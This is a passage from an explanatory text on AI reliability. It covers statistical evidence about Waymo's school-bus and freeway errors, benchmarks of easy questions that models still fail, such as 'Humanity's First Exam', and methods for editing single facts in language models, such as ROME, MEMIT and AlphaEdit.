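The same calculation now favours Waymo. In the first half of 2026, its cars drove about 3.5 million miles a week in the four areas where they had been running longest. At that pace, they would have driven some 73 million miles in the roughly 21 weeks from the end of March to early November, excluding the summer holiday. If they received no citations over that distance, the upper bound on the citation rate would be one per 24 million miles, about a twentieth of the rate in autumn 2025. If Waymo's statement is right, later changes may have achieved what the November fix did not.

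Three things weaken this conclusion. NHTSA counts incidents rather than citations, and a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited. Cameras on Austin's buses record violations, but other districts may not have them. The encounters are also not independent. A fleet may meet the same buses at the same stops every morning, and a thousand easy encounters at one stop are little evidence of how the cars would handle an awkward one elsewhere.

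The third weakness is that the software keeps changing. Strictly, n should include only encounters with the current version, because the school-bus error came with an update. A company that releases new software every few weeks may never drive enough miles with one version to confirm that a rare error is gone. Relying on a period without incidents is also risky. The incidents that led to the November recall began at least 14 weeks after Waymo resumed freeway driving.

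Simulation can supply far more encounters with school buses than the road can. Engineers can replay a recorded failure with the new software, then vary the position of the bus, the timing of its lights and the children around it. They can also run the old and new versions on the same thousands of scenes to find negative flips before any car gets the update.

But the 3/n rule then applies only to encounters like the simulated ones. Suppose the software passes 30,000 simulated encounters without a failure, which gives an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate. If one real encounter in 1,000 is of a kind missing from the simulator, and the car always fails on it, the true failure rate is at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the bound. More runs of the same simulation would lower the bound without making the car safer. Engineers need road driving, staged tests and reports from other people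 to find the missing kinds of encounter.

### Whether lower total harm is enough

One could still argue that the odd errors matter little. By Waymo's figures, its cars have had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo knew of no collisions from the original school-bus fault or from the closed-lane incidents in the autumn. If a regulator had kept the cars off all roads until they stopped making strange mistakes, and people had driven those miles instead, there would probably have been hundreds more injury crashes, and the injuries would have been no less serious because the errors behind them were familiar.

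This is a strong argument for letting the cars drive on city streets. A common reply is that every car in a fleet runs the same software and shares its errors, whereas human drivers make their mistakes separately. For example, seven cars entered construction lanes in the Bay Area on one day, and five did so in Phoenix on another.

Suppose 1,000 drivers across a city meet an unusual road condition, and each has an independent 1% chance of making a dangerous mistake. About ten will make it, and more than 20 almost never will. Now suppose 1,000 cars running identical software meet the same condition, and there is a 1% chance that the software can't handle it. The expected number of mistakes is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that no car makes the mistake and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do.

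If each mistake causes the same harm regardless of how many others occur, the two cases are equally bad on average, so shared errors don't defeat the argument from total harm. Shared errors are worse when harm grows faster than the number of mistakes. For example, a thousand cars stuck in floodwater during an evacuation could do more than a hundred times the harm of ten, because only the larger number could block the roads for everyone.

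A record of 271 million miles contains many ordinary intersections, but perhaps only a handful of major floods or unusual freeway closures. If the whole fleet fails in the same conditions, a thousand cars in one flood provide little more evidence than one car would. The average over those miles can therefore be accurate for common driving but leave out a rare event that would change it. This matters more as the fleet grows and spreads to new places.

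Shared software also has an advantage, because one correction reaches every car. Waymo installed its school-bus fix on all the affected cars within 12 days, and restricted driving near likely floods on the day of the incident. No regulator could change the habits of thousands of human drivers that quickly. But the advantage depends on the correction working. The June freeway update reached every car and did not prevent the incidents in October and November.

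Restricting where and when the cars drive is an alternative to accepting the errors or removing the cars entirely. Waymo's evidence of lower harm comes mainly from surface streets, so taking the cars off freeways gives up little of the benefit it has demonstrated. Austin's request was narrower still, covering only the hours when students travel to and from school. Whether Waymo should have agreed depends on how many injuries the cars prevent during those hours and how many illegal passes the restriction would avoid, and the citywide averages don't include either number.

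## General-purpose AI models on questions that people find easy

People ask general-purpose AI models about almost anything, and the quality of the answers now varies widely. In September 2026, OpenAI announced AI-assisted, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, followed in November. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites both results, then tests whether current models can do things like count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them.

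### How the researchers chose 544 questions

Kelly and colleagues at Google started from failures that people had shared on social media. They sorted these into kinds, such as counting objects, reading signs, reversing strings and tracking an object through a series of moves, and wrote new questions of each kind. A question qualified only if at least one of five models available in mid-2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was easy to explain and needed no special knowledge, and that it would look absurd for a leading model to get it wrong.

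The researchers then wrote four variants of each question, changing names, layout or the order of clauses but keeping the skill and the difficulty. They also required that at least one model, from a panel that had grown to seven, answer each variant incorrectly. This produced 315 families of five questions. They removed 64 families because fewer than three of four people had solved the original question, and another 115 after an audit found problems such as ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers or variants that changed the task. As with ImageNet, many of the apparent failures came from faulty test material. The researchers then dropped one variant from each remaining family, leaving 136 families of four, or 544 questions. Of these, 316 include an image.

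### What people scored

Four people answered the original question in each family, using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. They were right 80.3% of the time across all 315 questions and 90.8% of the time on the 136 that the researchers kept. The second figure is probably slightly too high, because the researchers used the same answers to choose those questions.

Even 90.8% is lower than the best models' scores, which suggests that competent people do not almost always get many of these questions right. The people's mistakes were mostly slips, such as adding or omitting a letter when listing the capitals in a sentence. All four people solved 86 of the 136 questions, but that too is weak evidence that people almost always get those questions right. If each person had only an 80% chance of solving a question, all four would still solve it 41% of the time.

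The models did no better on those 86 questions, averaging 89% on them and 93% on the questions that one of the four people missed.

### Sixteen right answers in a row

Each model answered every question six times without tools. The usual score is the share of answers that are right. Kelly and colleagues added a stricter one, the chance that a model gets 16 answers right in a row, four for each question in a family. If c of the six answers to a question are right, the chance that four of them picked at random are all right is

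(ways to choose 4 from c) / (ways to choose 4 from 6)

A family's score is the product, over its four questions, of the chance that four answers picked at random from the model's six are all correct. Suppose a model gets three questions right all six times and the fourth right five times out of six. It has answered 23 of 24 correctly, or 95.8%. For the fourth question, only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four answers leave out the wrong one, so the family's score is 1 × 1 × 1 × 5/15, or 33%.

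| Model | Right on one try | Family score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on one try, but their family scores, which count a family only if all 16 answers are right, averaged 86%. A person who made a careless mistake in one of every 100 answers would do about the same, getting all 16 right in 85% of families (0.99¹⁶). Kelly and colleagues didn't test people on the variants or on repeated tries, so we can't tell from this exam whether people are more consistent.

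### Errors in reading pictures

The researchers used a language model to label the causes of the wrong answers, and it classified about 73% as errors of visual perception. A second model classified 72% that way. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path and miscounting objects, often by one. The share is high partly because 58% of the questions include images. But people were most accurate on vision questions, and across 19 kinds of question, the ones people found easier tended to be harder for the models.

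Most current models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, and users can often choose how much they reason. Changing this setting from low to high raised Gemini 4 Carbon's family score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and symbol handling, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. A plausible explanation is that written steps help a model carry out a procedure but can't recover a detail it misread in the picture.

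When one of the 12 best models failed in a family of four questions, it usually failed on just one and answered the other three correctly every time. Different models often failed on the same question. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question. There were 78 wrong answers in 108 tries at that question, compared with 11 wrong answers on the other three combined.

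### What choosing failed questions does to the figures

The exam doesn't measure how often models fail on everyday easy questions, because the researchers discarded every question that the panel answered without error. A model that gets 2% of these questions wrong could have a much lower error rate in ordinary use.

Choosing questions because a model failed them also favours failures that repeat. Suppose two models each get 1% of answers wrong on 10,000 easy questions. The first makes errors at random, while the second always fails the same 100 questions. If each question were asked four times, the first model would fail about 394 questions at least once, and the second would fail its 100. If the researchers then retested each model on the questions it had failed, the first would score about 99% and the second zero, although both have the same error rate on the full set.

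As with the hard ImageNet pictures, the models used to choose the questions are at a disadvantage. GPT-5.5, which scored 84.5% on one try, was one of these models, so comparing it with a later model would exaggerate progress. Of the 18 models in the main comparison, 16 came out after the researchers finished collecting questions, so comparisons among them are fairer.

### Why letters are hard to count

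For a long time, even the largest language models answered that "strawberry" contains two r's. This is the best-known failure on an easy text question, and its cause is fairly well understood.

Before text reaches a language model, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes the usual method, byte-pair encoding, which starts from very small units and repeatedly joins the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a large collection of text.

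*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) shows that GPT-4's tokeniser splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". Suppose these tokens have the identification numbers 501, 88 and 7340. The model uses each number to look up a list of learned weights, and all its further calculations start from those lists. The numbers themselves don't indicate where the r's are. To count the r's correctly, the model must have learned that the first token contains one r, the second none and the third two, and it must then add these counts.

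A model can learn the letters in a token from text that spells words out, but it has to do so separately for each token. A capital letter or an opening bracket can change how the tokeniser splits a word, and the variants of "strawberry" that Rabe and colleagues list involve 22 different tokens.

Training small models on input that also included the spelling of each token raised their accuracy at counting letters from 12.6% to 27.4% and changed their count of the r's in "strawberry" from two to three. This supports the explanation that models miscount letters because their input doesn't include them. But the models still got most counts wrong and could not spell words backwards at all, so missing letters were only part of the problem.

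### How models came to count the letters

In early 2025, *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* reported that GPT-4o often miscounted the r's in words from a random set of 7,790. By November 2025, the leading models correctly counted the r's in "strawberry" when Rabe and colleagues asked them directly. But after a few attempts with misspelled or made-up words, the researchers still got wrong answers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Google's Gemini, for example, failed on a "strawberry" with an extra r and a stray bracket.

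Screenshots collected in January 2026 suggest that developers had trained recent models on the question of how many r's are in "strawberry". The screenshots can't establish how often models failed on variants of the question, but the training seems to have corrected the original answer reliably without generalizing much.

Working step by step is a more general remedy. *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025) found that models counted well when they reasoned in steps and separators kept the letters apart, but not when the tokeniser joined letters in the usual way. When a word is spelled out as "s, t, r, a, w", each letter tends to get its own token, and the model can keep a running count. A model that can run programs can avoid the problem, since a one-line program counts letters correctly in any word. However, the model may answer without running a program when a question looks easy.

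Humanity's First Exam provides good evidence that more reasoning also reduces failures on new questions. GPT-6.2 Astra's family score on mathematics and symbol handling, which includes reversing and reordering strings, rose from 57.2% with little reasoning to 98.3% at its highest reasoning setting, both without tools. The questions were new, so the model could not have memorised their answers. Developers train models to reason this way, so this is also a success for retraining, but the training was on a general method rather than on one embarrassing question.

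### The car wash

In early 2026, another question spread widely. Someone wants to wash a car and asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there.

Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, asked each model ten times whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash a short distance away. Eleven models had answered correctly in an earlier single run, but only five were right all ten times, and 33 were never right. The reason given in most wrong answers was that walking such a short distance is more efficient. Of 10,000 people who got the same question, 71.5% chose driving. Some of the others may have clicked carelessly, but more than a quarter of people chose wrong, so this is hardly a mistake that humans would not make.

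Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was among the five models that always passed. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested it on 1,145 requests that were padded with distracting numbers and contained a similar trap, such as a plan to fuel a battery-electric car at a petrol station. It avoided the trap in 44.5% of them, and the best of the 12 models managed 54.8%. Wu and colleagues had selected and rewritten the requests to make a model fail, and many are stranger than the original question, so these figures don't measure how often models fail on everyday requests. They do show that a model can pass the original question every time and still fail on related ones.

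When Wu and colleagues asked about the relevant fact without the distracting task, the models usually answered correctly. Extra instructions in the prompt also prevented many of the failures, with no change to the weights. But such instructions can fail inside longer prompts. In Jo's *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the car-wash question correctly in none of 20 tries with a bare prompt, and in 85% of tries when the prompt told it to set out the situation, task, action and result. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), found that the same instruction worked on Sonnet 4.6 in all 100 tries, but the success rate fell to between 0% and 30% inside the longer prompts of a working product.

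Updates to the models had mixed effects. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, chorrocks repeated the test through public chat services. DeepSeek R1 failed in April 2026 but passed in May after an update. Mistral's chat service answered correctly in two of its three modes in the first test, but in none after a newer model replaced the old one. Each result comes from a single run, though, and six of the eleven models that initially passed Wunderlich's test failed at least once in ten runs.

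### Whether scale removes these errors or makes them rarer

One view is that larger models with more reasoning will stop making these mistakes. Results on SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning and trick questions, support this. An older version of its website lists OpenAI's o1-preview at 41.7% and nine people at 83.7%. SimpleBench later recorded 81.9% for Claude Fable, and has since struck out its claim that people outperform every tested model. Scores also rose on Humanity's First Exam, where Claude Fable 5.1 had a family score of 49.7% and its successor 73.7%. Neither model was on the panel that selected the questions.

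The opposing view is that improving the models only makes the errors rarer. To distinguish having no errors from having rarer ones, Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, proposes the zero-error horizon, the largest size up to which a model solves every problem of a given kind. GPT-5.2, told to give only the answer, multiplied all pairs of numbers up to 126 correctly but got 127 × 82 wrong. That multiplication is hard to do mentally, but GPT-5.2 also failed on much easier problems. It answered that 11000 contains an odd number of 1s, and that a string of 11 brackets was balanced, although a balanced string must have an even number of brackets.

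Sato also measured several sizes of Qwen2.5, an older family of models from Alibaba, on multiplication up to 99 × 99.

| Weights | Accuracy | Zero-error horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75.9% | 20 |
| 7 billion | 93.2% | 22 |
| 32 billion | 98.6% | 33 |
| 72 billion | 98.6% | 42 |

Scale reduced errors and extended the error-free range, or horizon, at different stages. Most of the errors disappeared between the two smallest models in the table, but the horizon hardly grew. Between the two largest, the horizon grew by more than a quarter with no change in accuracy. The horizon also depends on the wording of the request, so it does not guarantee error-free answers within that range. The 3-billion-weight model had a horizon of 15 with one prompt and 9 with another.

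In Humanity's First Exam, which asked each question six times, GPT-6.2 Astra gave 73 wrong answers in 3,264 tries. Its scores imply that about 66 of these came from 11 questions that it got wrong every time. Asking again or taking a majority vote would not have helped on those questions.

More reasoning also did not reduce the share of questions that Astra almost never got right. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, the chance that it got a question right four times in a row rose from 90.7% to 97.5%, but the chance that it got a question right at least once in four tries was 97.9% at both. Reasoning seems to have made Astra nearly always right on questions that it had previously got right only some of the time.

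Some of those 11 questions may have wrong reference answers, which account for a larger share of apparent errors as models make fewer real ones. In an audit of the wrong answers from all 18 models, an AI judged only 3% to be possibly correct, but the share could be higher for the best model. Six right answers are also weak evidence that an error is gone. By the calculation used for the school buses, a model that answers a question correctly six times could still fail on it up to 39% of the time.

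*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect a limit to how much reasoning helps. It treats reasoning as additional but unreliable evidence, which greatly reduces the largest uncertainties but leaves a floor. The paper assumes this floor, and its theory allows a better-trained successor to have a lower one. On vision questions, raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning from low to its highest setting left its family score roughly unchanged, at 75.4% and 73.9%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2%, so the new version improved where extra reasoning had not, but the exam can't show which changes in design or training were responsible.

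## How methods for changing one fact in a language model work

A developer who knows of one wrong answer may not want to wait for the next version of a model, or accept the new mistakes that come with it. In 2020, Sinitsin and colleagues tried to correct individual mistakes in networks already in use without changing their other behaviour. They pointed out that misclassifying one picture hardly matters in research but could cause a self-driving car to kill a pedestrian. They also cited a Facebook translation that turned "good morning" into "attack them" and led to an arrest. Later work on model editing has mostly dealt with language models and simple facts, such as a person's native language.

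### Training a network to be easy to correct

Sinitsin and colleagues' method, Editable Training, prepares a network for corrections before anyone knows which ones it will need. During training, the procedure repeatedly takes a picture and a random label and makes up to ten gradient steps towards that label. It then measures whether the correction worked and how much the outputs for other pictures changed. Both measurements enter the training loss:

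total loss = ordinary loss + a × (remaining error on the corrected picture) + b × (change in outputs for other pictures)

The numbers a and b set how much the corrections count in the loss. Training computes the gradient of this loss through the correction steps, so it can find starting weights from which a later correction takes few steps and changes little else.

On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures, the researchers made 1,000 separate corrections, each towards a random, usually wrong label. With an ordinary network and plain gradient descent, a correction changed the average error on the test set by 3.8 percentage points. A better optimiser, applied to only part of the network, cut this change to 1.8 points, and Editable Training cut it to 0.9. The network's average error before any correction stayed at 6.3%.

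A more realistic test used 1,000 unaltered photographs from a collection on which standard networks are almost always wrong. Correcting one of them changed an ordinary network's average error on ImageNet by 4.5 points. For a network trained with the best version of Editable Training, the change was 0.15 points, or about 73 of the 50,000 test pictures. Because this is a net figure, the number of negative flips could be higher.

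The researchers also checked whether each correction carried over to the most similar picture they could find. The network gave that picture the corrected label about 86% of the time. They counted this as a success, but they had used another network to measure similarity, and similar pictures can show different things.

### Rewriting a rule in an image classifier

In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) corrected a classifier that had not been prepared in this way and often failed on vehicles in snow. They took one picture of a police van on a road and pasted a snow texture over the road. Then they changed the weights of one layer so that its output for the snowy patch matched its earlier output for the bare road.

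The method treats the layer as a memory that stores pairs of keys and values. The key is the list of numbers that enters the layer, and the value is the list that comes out. Here, the key for snow had to produce the value for road. The edit used only the pasted picture as an example, but it also reduced errors on real photographs of other vehicles in snow. Fine-tuning on the same example did not reduce those errors.

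The side effects were small. Of 246 ImageNet test pictures that contained snow, the classifier got 227 right before the edit and 224 after it.

A second edit dealt with an attack on CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. A piece of paper reading "iPod" made it classify household objects as iPods. Santurkar and colleagues edited CLIP to treat the word like a blank area, which removed all the errors the attack caused in their test. Fine-tuning several layers also fixed many of these errors, but less reliably. It also caused other problems, such as linking the word "iPod" to whatever object the training example showed.

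In a larger set of artificial tests, editing and fine-tuning both corrected errors in the category that supplied the examples. Editing also helped with other categories, often lowering errors there by more than 20 percentage points, whereas fine-tuning usually caused more errors there than it fixed. This is good evidence for editing over fine-tuning when a developer has only a few examples from one category. It is weaker evidence about how editing compares with retraining on a large and varied collection. As with the waterbirds, a developer also has to know what is going wrong before choosing the edit.

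### Where a language model recalls a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) brought the idea of keys and values to language models with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method they introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. One example edit comes from *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which uses it to expose failures when the question is negated. An unedited model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "French", and the edit should change this to "English", which is false. Researchers often test editing methods on false answers because the model is unlikely to favour them already, so a success must come from the edit.

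In a model of the GPT kind, each token has a list of numbers called a hidden state, which every layer updates:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward part handles each token separately, using two matrices (tables of weights). The first matrix and a non-linear function produce a list of numbers, k. ROME edits the second matrix, W, which turns k into the output Wk.

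To choose the layer, Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing, which runs the model three times on the same sentence:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the sentence normally, and the researchers save every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the tokens of "Danielle Darrieux". The model can no longer tell who the sentence is about, and the probability of "French" drops.
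3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved hidden state, for one token at one layer. If the probability of "French" recovers, that state carried information needed for the answer.

They did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, already knew. The average probability of the right word was 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted one. Restoring a single hidden state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token around the middle layers raised it by up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

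Meng and colleagues concluded that the feed-forward parts of the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name. The pattern has exceptions, such as the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, for which the decisive word was "Mitsubishi" rather than "Electric".

Their edits also worked best at the last token of the name and in the middle layers, which fits the tracing results. But *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports "surprising differences" between editing and localisation by causal tracing, so tracing may be a poor way to choose which layer to edit.

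### The key, the value and the update

To compute a key for Danielle Darrieux, ROME runs the model on short random texts that end with her name and averages k at the last token, "Darrieux". Averaging makes the edit depend less on the words before the name.

Next, the method uses gradient descent, with all the weights fixed, to search for a value v that makes "English" likely when v replaces the layer's normal output at "Darrieux". A second term in the loss keeps the model's continuations of "Danielle Darrieux is a" close to what they were, so that the model still describes her as an actress.

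The last step changes W so that the key produces the new value:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The term v − Wk is the difference between the wanted output and the current one. C is the uncentred covariance of the keys to be preserved, calculated as the sum of qqᵀ over a sample of other keys q, where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. C⁻¹ is the inverse of C. Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 keys produced by running the model on Wikipedia text.

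The formula gives the matrix that maps the key k exactly to v while changing the outputs for the sampled keys as little as possible, measured by the sum of the squared changes. The update is "rank-one" because each row of the change is a multiple of the same row, (C⁻¹k)ᵀ.

For any other key q, the output changes by

(v − Wk) × ((C⁻¹k)ᵀq / (C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The fraction is 1 for the edited key and 0 for a key whose output the edit doesn't change. Like the dot product of gradients in retraining, it measures how much a change made for one input affects another, but ROME can use C to keep the fraction small for common keys.

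### The update on a 2×2 matrix

Suppose each key and each output has two numbers, and the first number in the output favours "French" while the second favours "English". The rows of W are (1, 1) and (0, 0), and the key for Darrieux is k = (1, 1). The output is then Wk = (2, 0), so the model answers "French". The wanted value is v = (2, 3), so the gap is v − Wk = (0, 3).

The sample of other keys contains nine copies of (1, 0) and one of (0, 1), all belonging to French speakers. C therefore has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The update follows in three steps:

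- C⁻¹k = (1/9, 1)
- (C⁻¹k)ᵀk = 1/9 + 1 = 10/9
- (C⁻¹k)ᵀ divided by 10/9 = (0.1, 0.9)

Multiplying the gap by this row leaves the first row of W unchanged and adds (0.3, 2.7) to the second. The last column of the table shows the result of using k in place of C⁻¹k, which ignores the sample.

| Key | Copies in the sample | Output before | Output after ROME | Output after an update without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
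| Darrieux (1, 1) | none | (2, 0) | (2, 3) | (2, 3) |
| Common key (1, 0) | 9 | (1, 0) | (1, 0.3) | (1, 1.5) |
| Rare key (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 2.7) | (1, 1.5) |

Both updates change Darrieux's language to English. ROME keeps the right answer for the common key, whereas the update without C gives the wrong answer for all ten sampled keys. But ROME changes the output for the rare key far more than the update without C, and the answer for the person with that key becomes "English".

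The formula gives this outcome because the total squared change is 9 × 0.3² + 2.7² = 8.1, compared with 10 × 1.5² = 22.5 for the simpler update. A rare key counts once in that total, just as a rare example counts once in the average training loss. Real keys have thousands of entries, so such conflicts are much easier to avoid, but the edit still protects common directions more strongly than rare ones.

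### How ROME's edits scored

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false facts with rephrased questions and questions about similar subjects. For example, after changing Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, they could check whether the model still gave physics as the field of Robert Millikan, another physicist. Questions about similar subjects are a harder test of locality than randomly chosen questions, because their answers are the ones an edit is most likely to change by mistake.

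The scores below are for GPT-2 XL, with each fact edited separately.

| Method | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Reliability and generality here each measure the share of questions for which the new answer has become more probable than the old one. Locality is the share of questions about similar subjects for which the true answer is still more probable than the inserted one. The model need not give either answer, so these tests are easier to pass than ones that check its reply.

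ROME nearly passes all three tests, and its locality is only 2.7 points below the unedited model's. By these measures, developers can apparently correct an error in a simple fact about a named subject at a single place in the weights. This counts against a strong version of the second premise, that developers cannot correct an error at a single place.

The edited model also made some use of the new fact in the text it generated. After an edit that moved Liberty Island to Scotland, the model placed Loch Lomond nearby. In other cases, the edit also changed what kind of thing the subject was. The model described a video game that the edit attributed to Microsoft as "a standard for Microsoft Office". Fifteen volunteers compared samples and found ROME's text more consistent with the new facts than text from limited fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.

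ROME's developers meant it mainly as a tool for studying how models store facts. It edits one fact at a time and in one direction, so a model that learns a new answer about the Space Needle may not give the matching answer when asked about Seattle's landmark. The developers did not test logical, spatial or numerical knowledge. A missed fracture or a misjudged ring of stones has no named subject whose key a developer could look up, so a good score on CounterFact is weak evidence that such errors would be as easy to correct as a single fact.

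### MEMIT: many facts in one update

ROME's exact constraint becomes a problem when a developer applies ROME repeatedly. On GPT-J, which has six billion weights, ROME worked well for ten successive edits but began to deteriorate at 32. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduced MEMIT, which calculates one update for thousands of facts together.

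MEMIT puts the new keys side by side in a matrix K₁ and the corresponding gaps in a matrix R. The update to a layer is

change in W = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ is the average of qqᵀ over sampled old keys, multiplied by a number that sets the weight of old knowledge relative to new facts. The formula minimises the squared errors on the new facts plus the squared changes to the old outputs, so it need not fit any new fact exactly.

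In the 2×2 example, with C₀ equal to the earlier C, this compromise would raise Darrieux's "English" score only to 1.58, below her "French" score of 2, so the edit would fail. Counting the old keys half as much would raise "English" to 2.07, and the edit would succeed. The developer has to choose how much the old keys count.

MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers, six of them in GPT-J. It first finds the hidden state that the last of these layers should produce. The first layer then makes up a sixth of the difference between the current state and that target, the second a fifth of what remains, and so on until the sixth makes up the rest, so each layer contributes about equally. MEMIT recalculates the keys after each step because changing one layer alters the inputs to the next.

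After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9% for reliability, 88.6% for generality and 73.7% for locality, compared with 83.5% locality for the unedited model. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored about 50% on all three. Fine-tuning scored 99.4% for reliability and 77.0% for generality, but its locality was 46.9% and the model could no longer write coherent text.

Some facts were harder to change than others, and all the methods had trouble with the sport an athlete plays. Meng and colleagues note that MEMIT handles only facts that link a subject to an object, not mathematical, spatial or procedural knowledge.

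### AlphaEdit: avoiding directions already in use

MEMIT balances damage to old knowledge against success on new facts. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) instead restricts the update to directions that the preserved keys do not use, which form a null space. If a change to W gives zero when multiplied by every preserved key, the outputs for those keys stay exactly the same, however large the change is.

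AlphaEdit estimates the preserved keys from 100,000 facts taken from Wikipedia. It measures how strongly these keys use each direction and builds a matrix P that removes every direction in use. The update is then

change in W = R K₁ᵀP (K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

K_p contains the keys of earlier edits, so that new edits do not undo them. I is the identity matrix, which keeps the change small. P depends only on the preserved keys, so a developer can calculate it once and use it for every later edit.

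If the sample in the 2×2 example had contained only the nine common keys, (1, 0), the second direction would have been free. Ignoring the effect of I, AlphaEdit would have changed the second row of W from (0, 0) to (0, 3). Darrieux's output would have become (2, 3), as wanted, and the output for the common key would have stayed exactly at (1, 0). But the output for the rare key, (0, 1), would have become (1, 3), and its answer would have flipped. If the sample had included the rare key, no direction would have been free, and AlphaEdit could not have made the edit.

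The proof therefore covers only the sampled keys, not a rare case that the sample missed. In practice it is also approximate, because almost no direction is completely unused. Fang and colleagues treat a direction as free if its measured use is below 0.01. The resulting guarantee is narrower than that of provable repair, which ensures that a network's outputs meet a stated requirement.

The original test of AlphaEdit consisted of 2,000 CounterFact edits made one after another to LLaMA3, a model with eight billion weights. Suresh and Hariharan (2026) repeated the test with the published code in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*.

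| Method | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 83.3% | 67.8% | 46.6% |
| MEND | 63.2% | 61.2% | 45.4% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |
| AlphaEdit, repeated by Suresh and Hariharan | 99.3% | 93.4% | 69.0% |

The repeat confirms the main scores, but AlphaEdit's locality was still more than 20 points below the unedited model's. This is consistent with the proof, because the locality questions are about subjects similar to the edited ones, and the keys for those questions may lie partly in directions that the sample left free for edits, like the rare key in the example.

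AlphaEdit's lead also depends on the model. On GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.6%, 95.5% and 63.6% after the same number of edits, so AlphaEdit improved mainly on locality, where it scored 75.5%. Suresh and Hariharan found that AlphaEdit's advantage was uneven across newer model families and weakened after about 5,000 edits. On a Llama 3.2 model with one billion weights, reliability was 91.7% and locality fell from 85.1% to 60.0%.

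### MEND: training a second network to make the edits

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit calculate their updates from formulas. MEND, developed by Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, instead uses a second network to produce the updates. Editable Training prepares the original network for later corrections, whereas MEND trains only the second network.

MEND starts from the ordinary fine-tuning gradient for the new fact. For one matrix and one token, this gradient is also rank-one because it is the product of an error signal and the key. A plain gradient step on the 2×2 example would therefore use the row (1, 1), like the update without C, and disturb common and rare keys equally. MEND's second network transforms the error signal and the key before MEND multiplies them. In principle, this network could learn from training on many edits to replace (1, 1) with something like (0.1, 0.9).

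Meng and colleagues report that such an editor needs hours or days of training, but then makes an edit in about a tenth of a second, compared with two seconds for ROME. Its results also depend heavily on the training data. In the GPT-2 XL test, the standard version of MEND scored 65.4% for generality and 37.9% for locality. A version trained on CounterFact itself scored 97.0% for generality but only 5.5% for locality, so it gave the inserted answer for nearly every similar subject.

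MEND works poorly for large numbers of edits. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, its reliability was 15.7%, about the same as the unedited model's. Its locality was high, at 83.0%, only because the edits had hardly changed anything.

### SERAC and GRACE: corrections beside the model

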